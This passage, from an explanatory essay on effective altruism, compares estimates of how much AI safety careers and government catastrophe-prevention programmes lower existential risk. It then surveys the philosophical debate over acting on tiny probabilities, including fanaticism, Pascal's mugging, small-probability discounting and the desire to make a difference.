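Counting only people now alive, this saves about 160 lives in expectation. Hazem also counts future generations, with a discount for other causes of extinction. That puts 90 billion people at stake and raises the total to about 1,700 lives. The post's own result is $13.6 million in equivalent donations, or 3,400 lives at its stated cost of $4,000 per life, which is twice that total. In a comment, Hazem gives the reduction per doubling as 7% rather than 5%, but that explains only part of the gap.

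The 0.75% was a mistake. Hazem attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member pointed out that the group's estimate was 25%. Correcting this input multiplies the answer by 33, to about 0.6 microdooms, or 5,200 present lives. Hazem acknowledged the error, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

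There is no consensus estimate of the risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Hazem cites, forecasters with strong track records put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and specialists put it at 3%. The median estimate in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers was 5%.

The other inputs have even less evidence behind them. The reduction per doubling comes from the comment on the 2022 estimate, which suggested 5% to 10% without measuring anything. Hazem describes the 30% as a judgement call, but cites evidence that people in the field are not fully replaceable: applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. But a growing pool of applicants could equally mean that somebody else would have taken the job.

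### From a year per life to five minutes per life

A rough estimate from April 2026 uses two very different sets of guesses. The low version assumes that 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and together have a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. It also assumes that extinction would come in 30 years and take the last ten years of life from people now alive. Each year of one researcher's work then saves about 40 years of life, or roughly one life.

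In the middle version, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points, with extinction ten years away. Each year of one researcher's work then saves about a million years of life, or one life for every five minutes.

The second answer is about 24,000 times the first. The expected reduction in risk rises from 0.01 points to 2.5, a factor of 250. The smaller field and the shorter working period each contribute a factor of four, and the earlier date of extinction, longer lives and a growing population together contribute a factor of about six. Both answers are averages, calculated by dividing the field's total effect by the number of people in it, so they probably overstate what one more person would add.

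Converting all these estimates to microdooms makes them easier to compare.

| Estimate | Assumed effect of the work | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic curve, 350 workers | 20 points from 100,000 people | 49 |
| Logarithmic curve, 1,100 workers | 20 points from 100,000 people | 16 |
| Straight line | 10 points from 9,650 extra people | 10 |
| Pareto version, average | 10 points from 350 people | 286 |
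| Pareto version, middle person | 10 points from 350 people | 31 |
| Hazem, stated inputs | 5% of a 0.75% risk per doubling | 0.02 |
| Hazem, corrected risk | 5% of a 25% risk per doubling | 0.6 |
| April 2026, low version | 1% chance of 1 point from 10,000 people | 0.01 |
| April 2026, middle version | 50% chance of 5 points from 2,500 people | 10 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things, such as a whole career or 3.6 years of junior work, but mostly because every entry in the middle column is an assumption. The highest results deserve the most suspicion because they are more likely to come from generous assumptions than from unusually effective work.

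Even the lowest figure, 0.01 microdooms, equals 83 present lives saved in expectation, far more than most people save in a career. It is also only a one-in-100-million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, and whether probabilities that small should count is a separate question.

### What a government should pay

A government can do much more than one person, so it may aim for a reduction closer to the 0.1 percentage points of the running example. Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year programme for the United States that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five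 billion people. Humanity might eventually recover from such an event, so the risk they estimate is not quite the same as existential risk.

With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The programme therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which across 330 million people saves 181,500 lives in expectation. To put a price on these lives, governments use the *value of a statistical life*, which they work out from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one expected life.

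The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a life is $7 million, which makes 181,500 lives worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, leaving $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The programme is therefore worth its cost to them even if they care nothing about foreigners or future generations.

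This result depends on the programme lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points. At a cost of $400 billion, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.062 points, or 0.077 if only Americans now alive count. To make the 0.1-point figure plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and think 0.5 points more likely. On their estimate that the risk over the decade is about 1.85%, a reduction of 0.1 points would cut the risk by 5%, and 0.5 points would cut it by 27%. A 5% cut seems modest for $400 billion, but the imagined worlds, like the 1,000 futures earlier, only illustrate that figure and are not evidence for it.

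Shulman and Thornley's case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can rely on a kind of disaster that has already happened. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year and make up over 90% of the spending they itemise, so nearly the whole programme might pay for itself even if it prevented nothing worse than another COVID-19. They still have to assume that the measures would prevent a fifth of such pandemics, but outbreaks are common enough to provide some evidence about what works.

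The programme looks less impressive to a donor who can give anywhere in the world. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of an event that would kill five billion people saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each, which is 16 times GiveWell's price for saving a life. A government that already pays millions of dollars to save one of its citizens should still find this attractive. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible per dollar would need to believe in a larger reduction or care about future generations to choose it.

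On the same figures, self-interest is a weak motive for doing the work. At $7 million per statistical life, one microdoom is worth $7 to each American, including the person who achieves it, and about $2.3 billion to the country. Shulman and Thornley describe this as a collective action problem, in which almost everybody benefits from a safer world but the few who work for it bear most of the burden. They think people who care about others, or about the long-term future, will have to take the lead.

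In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones also counts only people now alive, but recommends far more spending. In his baseline, AI poses a 1% existential risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

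These numbers seem inconsistent. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP. The model appears to compare the benefit with one year of lost consumption rather than ten. If all ten years count, the baseline justifies no spending.

Even without this correction, the recommendation depends on how much spending lowers the risk. Jones ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. In 33% of them the best budget was zero, essentially because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. His baseline implies that $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume for their programme. Both figures could be right, since the two programmes address different risks, but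 neither was measured.

### Whether the work helps at all

Researchers can't run a trial to measure how much a safety programme lowers existential risk, because they can't observe this century both with and without the programme. A trial of bed nets, by contrast, can compare villages that have nets with villages that don't. If humanity survives, researchers will learn very little from that about whether the programme mattered. They can measure intermediate results, such as how quickly a monitoring network detects an outbreak, but they still have to guess how much those results lower the risk of catastrophe. Hazem admits that the whole AI safety field might lower the risk by 0.03 points or by 3, depending almost entirely on this guess.

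A person or programme could also raise the risk. In a reply to Hazem, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the hard part is making sure one's work helps rather than harms. He thought that even useless research does harm because it distracts people, and that exaggerating its value encourages false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought that much past safety research had made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. None of the career estimates in the table accounts for possible harm.

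Hazem suggested accounting for possible harm by assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8%, so the possibility of harm removes only a fifth of the benefit. In general, if good and bad effects are equally large and the chance of a good one is *p*, the expected benefit is the original estimate multiplied by 2*p* − 1. At 70% that leaves 40% of the benefit, and at 55% only 10%. Below 50%, the work does more harm than good in expectation, so a larger estimate of its impact is a stronger reason to avoid it.

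Another commenter on Hazem's post cited the default settings for a small project on AI misalignment in a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The defaults are a 96.4% chance that the project has no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. Out of 1,000 such projects, about 964 would change nothing, 25 would help and 11 would do harm. These figures are also assumptions, but they show the possible outcomes more clearly than a single number of microdooms does.

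Dickens advised that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of how earlier work did harm and a plan for avoiding the same mistakes. He considered this more important than adjusting the inputs of a cost-effectiveness model. He is surely right for anyone who thinks the chance that a project helps is close to 50%. A small change in that probability could reverse their decision, while a tenfold error in the size of the workforce would not change whether the estimate is positive or negative.

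## Whether tiny probabilities may be ignored

The lowest of the career estimates puts one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe at one in 100 million. Many people feel that such a small chance isn't worth acting on, however many lives are at stake, and some philosophers agree.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen begins an introductory essay, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, with a choice between two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain, and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Charity B will probably save nobody, but it saves ten lives in expectation, and many people would choose it. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also saves ten lives in expectation, and so does a 10^−26 chance of saving 10^27. A donor who takes the last gamble instead of giving to Charity A lets one person die and will almost certainly save nobody. But anyone who chose Charity B for its expected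 value should also prefer that gamble to Charity A, because its expected value is the same as Charity B's.

### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom turned this worry into a story known as Pascal's mugging. A mugger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal is almost sure that the mugger is lying, but the promised reward is so large that paying has the higher expected value, and the mugger could promise more if it didn't.

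Pascal could refuse by giving the mugger's story a probability of exactly zero. But Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that no evidence could then change his mind, even if the mugger took him to the Seventh Dimension. It would be more sensible for Pascal to become more sceptical as the promises grow. If doubling the reward more than halves the probability he gives it, a larger promise gives him no more reason to pay. That may well be the right reaction to muggers, but it doesn't help with Charity B's successors, because we stipulated their probabilities.

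Kosonen also retells a version by Dylan Balfour that is closer to existential risk. A stranger in a pub warns Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable. The stranger says that the brewery that makes a certain ale also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. Anyone who accepts the arithmetic behind a career worth 0.01 microdooms has to explain why the same arithmetic doesn't justify buying the pint.

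Philosophers use the word *fanaticism* for the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, however small, having that probability of a large enough good is better than having the finite good for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be is committed to this view.

Wilkinson is one of the few philosophers who defend fanaticism (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020). His example is a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that the research would allow infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is one in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value. Wilkinson admits that favoring the research goes against his own intuition, but he thinks the alternatives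 are worse.

### The argument for fanaticism

The simplest argument, set out in Kosonen's essay, comes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. A woman has one year left to live. The devil offers her ten happy years instead, with a probability of 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. She accepts. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². She accepts again because the prize is ten times as large and her chance of getting it has fallen by only a tenth of a percent. After ten trades she has a 99% chance of ten billion years. After 50,000 trades she will almost certainly die at once, with less than one chance in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years.

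Each trade looked like an improvement. To avoid fanaticism, she has to either hold that at some point no prize, however enormous, could make up for another tiny drop in her chance of getting it, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better than what she started with. Most people would want her to stop trading at some point, but it is hard to say when.

Another argument, which Wilkinson developed and Kosonen's essay simplifies, uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose someone can create one happy life for certain or take a 24% chance of creating five. There is also a distant planet that she can't affect. It will have no happy lives in exactly the cases where her gamble would succeed, and otherwise it will have one, two, three or four, with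 a 19% chance of each. The table gives the chance of each total number of happy lives across the two places.

| Total number of happy lives | If she plays safe | If she gambles |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 76% | 81% |
| At least 3 | 57% | 62% |
| At least 4 | 38% | 43% |
| At least 5 | 19% | 24% |

Gambling is at least as likely to reach any given total, and usually more likely, so it is better for the universe as a whole. If events on a planet she can't affect are irrelevant to her choice, gambling must also be better when that planet is left out. The same reasoning works if the chance is tiny rather than 24%. It applies to a chance just above one in a million of creating a million lives, if the distant planet may have anywhere from zero to 999,999 lives.

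Somebody who accepts stochastic dominance but refuses a tiny chance of an enormous payoff must let distant events affect her choice. Wilkinson likewise objects that people who reject fanaticism may need to know what happened in ancient Egypt before they can choose between two charities today.

The philosopher Jeffrey Russell has proved that the two principles conflict, which makes the argument less secure than it looks. Suppose one game creates 2^*n* happy lives if a coin first lands heads on flip *n*, and a second game creates one fewer. By stochastic dominance, the first game is better than the second. If distant events are irrelevant, playing the first game on two planets must also be better than playing the second on both. But suppose the same series of flips determines the outcome on both planets, and when the second game is played, another coin decides which planet gets a single life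 and which gets 2^(*n*+1) − 1. Each planet still has the correct odds for the second game, yet the total is 2^(*n*+1), exactly what playing the first game on both planets would create.

This contradiction arises only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. A fanatic could say that distant events are irrelevant only in finite gambles, but would then have to explain why the principle fails in infinite ones. Wilkinson prefers to restrict the principle to gambles that are independent of the distant events, and he has a more complicated version of the argument for those gambles. Kosonen describes the debate as inconclusive.

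### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

The most direct way to reject fanaticism is small-probability discounting, or treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when deciding. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defends it today. Someone who treats the chance that the mugger will deliver as zero has no reason to accept the offer, however large the promised reward.

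The difficulty is where to put the threshold. Kosonen collects three suggestions:

- The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, which reasonable people ignore.
- Condorcet chose one in 144,768. This is how much likelier a man of 47 is to die within a day than a man of 37, and he thought the difference would keep nobody awake.
- Monton's own threshold is about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row.

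In microdooms, Buffon's threshold is 100, Condorcet's is about 7, and Monton's is less than a billionth. Of the nine career estimates tabulated earlier, only the highest passes Buffon's threshold, while six pass Condorcet's. Even the lowest estimate is 20 million times Monton's threshold. Depending on the threshold, discounting small probabilities may therefore rule out nearly every career in AI safety or none of them, and Monton considers the choice of threshold subjective within reason.

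The main support for ignoring tiny probabilities is the intuition that paying Pascal's mugger is absurd. Wilkinson doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results are good reasons to distrust anyone's sense of which probabilities are small enough to ignore. They are weaker reasons to pay the mugger, because people can see that his offer is ridiculous even if they can't tell one in a thousand from one in a million.

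Discounting also depends on how people describe the possibilities. Kosonen asks whether to consider extinction by asteroid this century, or extinction by an asteroid that hits between one and two in the afternoon on 4 January 2055. Someone who divides the possibilities finely enough can ignore every one of them, even if the total risk is one in six. The simplest form of discounting also treats a tiny chance of saving a life as no better than no chance, even when taking it requires no sacrifice.

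She prefers a version called tail discounting. It ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, so it doesn't matter how finely anyone divides the outcomes. But extinction in the near future probably isn't at either extreme, because there is a substantial chance of a future full of suffering, which would be worse, and a substantial chance of a good one. So a tail discounter has to take extinction into account even if it is very unlikely.

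Many economists prefer to put a ceiling on how much value an outcome can have. This limits what the mugger can offer, but if the ceiling is high enough, Pascal should still pay. A ceiling also implies that saving some very large number of people for certain is better than saving any larger number with a probability of almost one.

### Small changes in middling probabilities

Reducing existential risk differs from Pascal's mugging in that neither outcome has a tiny probability, whether or not one acts. In the running example, acting lowers the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 19.9% and raises the probability of survival from 80% to 80.1%. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, observes that nearly every practical case is like this. A voter's candidate, for example, already has some middling chance of winning, and the vote slightly raises it rather than turning certain defeat into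 a minute chance of victory.

Tarsney thinks the worry about fanaticism remains, because people who object to giving up a sure good for a tiny probability will also object to giving it up for a tiny change in a larger probability. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion lives, if the future had even a 1% chance of containing 10^52 lives. Choosing that reduction over the billion lives sounds just as fanatical whether the starting risk is 20% or almost zero.

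But Tarsney proves that any theory that always favours a sure good over sufficiently small changes in probability must violate at least one of three plausible principles: preferences should never run in a cycle, an option that is clearly better in every respect should be preferred, and for any outcome there could be a better one and a worse one. Tail discounting and ceilings on value satisfy all three, so they can favour small changes in middling probabilities over a sure good as strongly as expected value does. Tarsney recommends a compromise in which a rational person may have no preference between the two, and so could give to bed nets or work on existential risk without making a mistake.

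### What discounting would do to the case for reducing risk

The case for reducing existential risk may rely on small probabilities in several places, and Kosonen considers three ways in which discounting them might undermine it. The first is that the catastrophes might be too unlikely to count. That is hard to believe of existential risk as a whole, which Ord puts at one in six for the next century. Even the forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is far above Buffon's threshold. But Ord's figure for asteroids and comets, one in a million, is below it.

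Most of the value of the future might also come from outcomes with small probabilities. If people who discount small probabilities ignore the chances that humans settle space or create digital minds, too few future lives may remain to justify reducing existential risk. Kosonen tests this with the example of a donor named Shivani, who has $10,000 and could save 2.5 lives by spending it on bed nets.

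| Use of the $10,000 | Absolute reduction in risk over the next century | Future lives needed to match bed nets | How long humanity must last, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The last column assumes a steady population of 11 billion people who each live 80 years. AI safety passes the test easily without space settlement or digital minds. It passes even in Thorstad's constant-risk model, where a risk of one in six per century makes the future worth six centuries, including this one, and Shivani's donation saves about eight lives in expectation. But if there are only 20 to 30 billion more births, as Geruso and Spears project, AI safety does only about as well as bed nets. Asteroid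 detection needs a very long future to pass.

These results are at least as uncertain as the earlier estimates. Kosonen assumes a 0.1% risk from AI and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. The second figure is a guess, though the first is cautious by the standards of people in the field.

The most serious challenge is that Shivani will almost certainly make no difference. If her threshold for ignoring small probabilities is above one in 10 billion, she can ignore the chance that a donation to AI safety prevents a catastrophe, and should buy bed nets instead. With Monton's lower threshold, she could ignore asteroids but would still have to consider AI safety and pandemics.

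Kosonen replies first that people who reason like this can end up going in circles. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% and, implausibly, Shivani ignores any difference of less than two percentage points. She has three options:

- **Bed nets** save two lives and leave the risk at 5%.
- **Pure safety work** lowers the risk to 3%.
- **Mixed work** lowers the risk to 4% and saves one life.

She prefers pure safety work to bed nets, because she counts a two-point difference in risk. She prefers bed nets to mixed work, because she ignores a one-point difference and saving two lives is better than saving one. But she also prefers mixed work to pure safety work, because she again ignores a one-point difference and saving one life is better than saving none.

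She could avoid the circle by comparing each option only with doing nothing, but she may then choose an option that could turn out worse than another and never better. Kosonen describes two space programmes and a discounter whose threshold is just above 2%. Without either programme, humanity will last a billion years. One programme offers a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. The other offers a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. The discounter ignores both chances of five billion years, so she chooses the programme with the 4% chance. But the programmes' results differ only in one event, with a probability of 1%, in which humanity would last five billion years under the rejected programme and two billion under the chosen one.

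### A hundred thousand people below the threshold

Her more important reply concerns what happens when many people reason this way. Suppose 100,000 people could each lower existential risk by one in two million, or half a microdoom, and their contributions add up. Together they would lower the risk by five percentage points, say from 20% to 15%. In the picture of 1,000 futures, that is 50 fewer catastrophes. But if they all ignore probabilities below one in a million, each will decide their own work is pointless, and the risk will stay at 20%.

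Reducing the risk by half a microdoom saves 4,150 present lives in expectation, and reducing it by five percentage points saves 415 million. Everyone in the group is unselfish, has the facts right and wants the same thing. They lose the five-point reduction because each of them rounds their own small contribution down to zero before anyone adds the contributions up.

Derek Parfit called cases of this kind "Each-We Dilemmas", in which we together do worse in a theory's terms if each of us does better. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he used voting to explain why small chances matter. One vote has a minuscule chance of deciding an election, but it would affect millions of people if it did, so its expected benefit may still be large. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can't give this explanation, because it relies on one. Parfit also thought that people sometimes ought to do an act that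 benefits nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people.

Kosonen concludes that people who ignore tiny probabilities have to consider whether everyone together has a substantial chance of making the difference. If they do consider this, they can't ignore existential risk, because on her cautious estimate $1 billion of AI safety work would lower it by at least one in 100,000. If they don't, their theory leads groups of well-meaning people to let avoidable disasters happen, and we should reject it. She thinks the case for reducing existential risk holds either way.

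Adding other people's chances to one's own doesn't justify paying the mugger. If a billion people each pay him, he either has magical powers or he doesn't, so the chance that anyone is rewarded is as small as if only one person had paid. The chances of 100,000 safety workers do add up, because each worker can prevent a catastrophe in futures where the others would have failed.

It is less clear why one person should care about a probability that only the whole group can change. Kosonen lists several possible reasons. Julia Nefsky argues that a vote can help elect a candidate without deciding the election, as long as the result is still open and depends on whether enough people vote. A rule-consequentialist would follow the rule that has the best results when people generally accept it. Evidential decision theorists, who treat their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose,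 have a reason to act as if they were deciding for all those people.

All of these require a decision about who belongs to the group. If it includes future generations or aliens, people might almost never be allowed to ignore a small chance. If it excludes them, the same dilemma can arise between the group and everyone outside it. Discounters must also let their choices depend on what distant strangers are doing, which is what Wilkinson found absurd about rejecting fanaticism.

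A simpler solution is not to round down. Each of the 100,000 people then has a good reason to contribute on an expected-value calculation, and nobody needs to settle who belongs to the group. The dilemma is therefore a strong objection to any threshold that excludes ordinary contributions to a shared effort. It is a much weaker objection to Monton's threshold. Even if all eight billion people alive each had an independent chance of success just below one in two quadrillion, the chance that any of them would succeed would be only about one in 240,000.

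### Seatbelts and careers

Many people who work on existential risk deny that they are gambling on tiny probabilities in any troubling sense. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2022) points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks. He thinks worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place when someone is trying to reduce a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred.

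The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, yet nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seatbelt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses this example.

But drivers don't decide about each journey separately. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years has, at that rate, about a one-in-1,000 chance of dying on the road. If a seatbelt halves the danger, always wearing one has a one-in-2,000 chance of saving the driver's life, which is five times Buffon's threshold. Monton recommends considering similar choices together when one person faces all of them. A discounter can therefore wear a seatbelt on every trip without acting on a one-in-a-million chance.

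A career is a lifetime of effort, so the fair comparison is with a lifetime of wearing seatbelts. On the logarithmic curve, one more person in a field of 1,100 contributes 16 microdooms, about a thirtieth of the reduction in risk a driver gets from the seatbelts. Somebody who uses Buffon's threshold could therefore consistently wear a seatbelt and turn down the career. Fastening a seatbelt also takes a few seconds, while a career may take forty years, so finding the seatbelt worthwhile doesn't commit anyone to the career.

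The seatbelt example is therefore a good answer to people who think nobody should ever act on a one-in-a-million chance, but not to those who want the main project of their life to have a decent chance of success.

Yudkowsky gives a better defence in *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*. When a large effort either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar will always add only a tiny amount to the probability of success. He would call the effort a Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability. By this test, the 100,000 people who together reduce the risk by five points are not making a Pascal's wager. Buying the man in the pub a drink is one, because the chance that humanity's survival depends on a brewery's electricity bill is negligible however many people do it.

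A related suggestion, from Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, is to ignore possibilities that are outlandish rather than merely unlikely. He imagines a warlord who, in exchange for his pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. He would pay her, but not a man who promised to save a quadrillion people by magic, even if both offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but consistent with how we understand the world, whereas the magic would require us to abandon most of what we believe about it. Pandemics and nuclear war are clearly not outlandish in this sense, but people disagree about some of the more exotic AI scenarios.

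Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence is often too coarse to assign a definite probability to a very unlikely outcome, so rounding down to zero is sometimes reasonable. This is a fair worry about the career estimates, which range from 0.01 to 286 microdooms and mostly rest on guesses. But we don't have to measure a one-in-two-million effect directly. The main difficulty is finding good evidence that 100,000 people together can lower the risk by five percentage points. With that evidence, we can divide the total reduction by 100,000 to get the average contribution.

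A driver controls all of her own journeys, but someone considering work on existential risk doesn't control what 100,000 other people do with their careers. She has little reason to stay away even if she therefore thinks it unrealistic to count their efforts along with her own. If the others are working on the problem, she can add her half a microdoom to their large effort. If they aren't, her own contribution will be larger, provided that returns diminish as they do on the logarithmic curve and the work doesn't need a full team to achieve anything.

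## Wanting to make a difference and wanting the world to be better

Somebody whose work lowers existential risk by half a microdoom has a one-in-two-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. In the interview *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Greaves concludes that people who want to be certain of making a difference shouldn't work on preventing extinction. Humanity will either go extinct early or it won't, and one person's contribution is very unlikely to change the outcome.

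She added that this follows only if people are risk-averse about their own impact. Someone who is instead risk-averse about how well the world goes gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes, and so seems to have more reason than most to prevent extinction.

### Ranking worlds and ranking one's own effect

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish wanting the world to be better from wanting to make a difference oneself. A purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for the world, while a person with difference-making preferences prefers the option through which she herself improves the world more. The two preferences usually coincide, which is why people who want to do good so often talk about making a difference.

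Wanting to make a difference and wanting the world to be better differ most clearly when "making a difference" means being the one who does the good deed. Suppose Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child drowning in a pond, and there is only room for one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer, which does not help the child.

Greaves and colleagues therefore measure the difference a person makes as how good the world is if she acts, minus how good it would have been if she had done nothing. By this measure, Jacinta does better to leave the rescue to Abdullah. But wanting to make a large difference, even by this measure, can lead to strange wishes. Jon is about to help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 others will die. If it is mild, he will save two people and one other will die. If Jon cares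 most about the size of his own effect, he should hope for the severe landslide.

The same could happen to a researcher whose work removes a fixed fraction of whatever existential risk there is. The higher the risk, the more of it she removes in absolute terms, so if her own impact is what matters to her, she should hope that the risk is high. This wish is unattractive but fairly harmless, because she can't choose how dangerous the world is. If she could, making it safer would count as part of her impact.

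Uncertainty alone doesn't make the two desires conflict either. The expected difference an action makes is the expected value of the world with the action minus its expected value without it. The value without it is the same for every option, so the option with the largest expected difference also has the highest expected value. The desires start to conflict when people are risk-averse about the difference they make.

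### A surer impact on a worse world

Difference-making risk aversion means preferring a surer personal impact to a larger expected one. Greaves and colleagues think it is common among donors, though their evidence is anecdotal. They describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give and believes that preventing extinction has the highest expected value. Her donation has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing it, so she is tempted to support a health charity instead. Another donor, Mustafa, thinks that each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. He expects slightly less from the second than from the first, but splitting his money between them lowers the chance that he achieves nothing from 50% to about 25%.

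Neither of them would reduce the risk to the world. Evie's gift to the health charity leaves the future about as uncertain as it was.

A coin-toss example shows how much the two kinds of risk can differ. The numbers represent how good the world will be.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Option A | 6 | 16 |
| Option B | 17 | 7 |
| Difference A makes | +6 | +6 |
| Difference B makes | +17 | −3 |

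Option A gives the world an even chance of ending up at a value of 6 or 16, and option B gives it an even chance of 7 or 17. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some, so it stochastically dominates A. But compared with doing nothing, A adds 6 for certain, while B has an even chance of adding 17 or leaving the world 3 worse off. Somebody who gives losses twice the weight of gains would value B's impact at (17 − 2 × 3) ÷ 2 = 5.5, and would therefore choose A.

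Greaves and colleagues argue that B's possible harm shouldn't count against it. Their argument, applied to these numbers, uses a third option, C, which leads to 16 on heads and 6 on tails. C offers the world the same chances as A, so someone who cares only about the world would be indifferent between them. B is better than C by 1 whichever way the coin lands, so they must prefer B to C, and therefore B to A.

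Playing safe can mean giving up a lot of expected impact. In the paper's example, the safe option adds 10 for certain, and the risky one adds nothing on heads and 20 plus a bonus on tails. A person who values her impact by its square root will choose the safe option unless the bonus is more than 20. (The paper puts the limit at 2.5, but its formula gives 20.) She may turn down an option with nearly twice the expected impact, even though that option stochastically dominates the one she chooses.

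This doesn't show that giving to bed nets instead of reducing existential risk is the same kind of mistake. Bed nets make the world at least slightly better in every future, including those that end in catastrophe, so in a simple comparison neither option dominates the other. Tarsney has argued that when we are very unsure how much value the rest of the universe contains, the option with the higher expected value will often dominate, much as the happy lives on a distant planet made a gamble dominate in the earlier argument for fanaticism. If Evie doesn't accept that reasoning, dominance gives her no reason to change her mind, though she still has to give up the idea that her caution is for the world's sake.

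### What happens if everyone plays safe

Suppose 1,000 people can each either save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. The gamble saves two lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. By the square-root rule, the certain life is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.14, so a risk-averse person chooses the certain life. If everyone does that, they save 1,000 lives, whereas if everyone gambles, about ten succeed and they save 2,000 lives on average. The gamblers save fewer than 1,000 lives only if four or fewer succeed, which happens about 3% of the time.

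Each gambler faces a huge risk of having no impact, but the group as a whole faces very little, and the people in danger have no reason to care which gambler saves them.

Greaves gives a variant, in a talk also called *On the desire to make a difference*, in which two people are certain to save fewer lives if both play safe than if both bet. Each can save two lives for certain or bet on the same coin. One person's bet saves five lives on heads and nobody on tails, and the other's does the reverse, so if both bet, they save five lives however the coin lands. But someone sufficiently averse to risk in her own impact will take the certain two whatever the other does. Two such people will therefore save only four lives, an outcome Greaves calls collective defeat.

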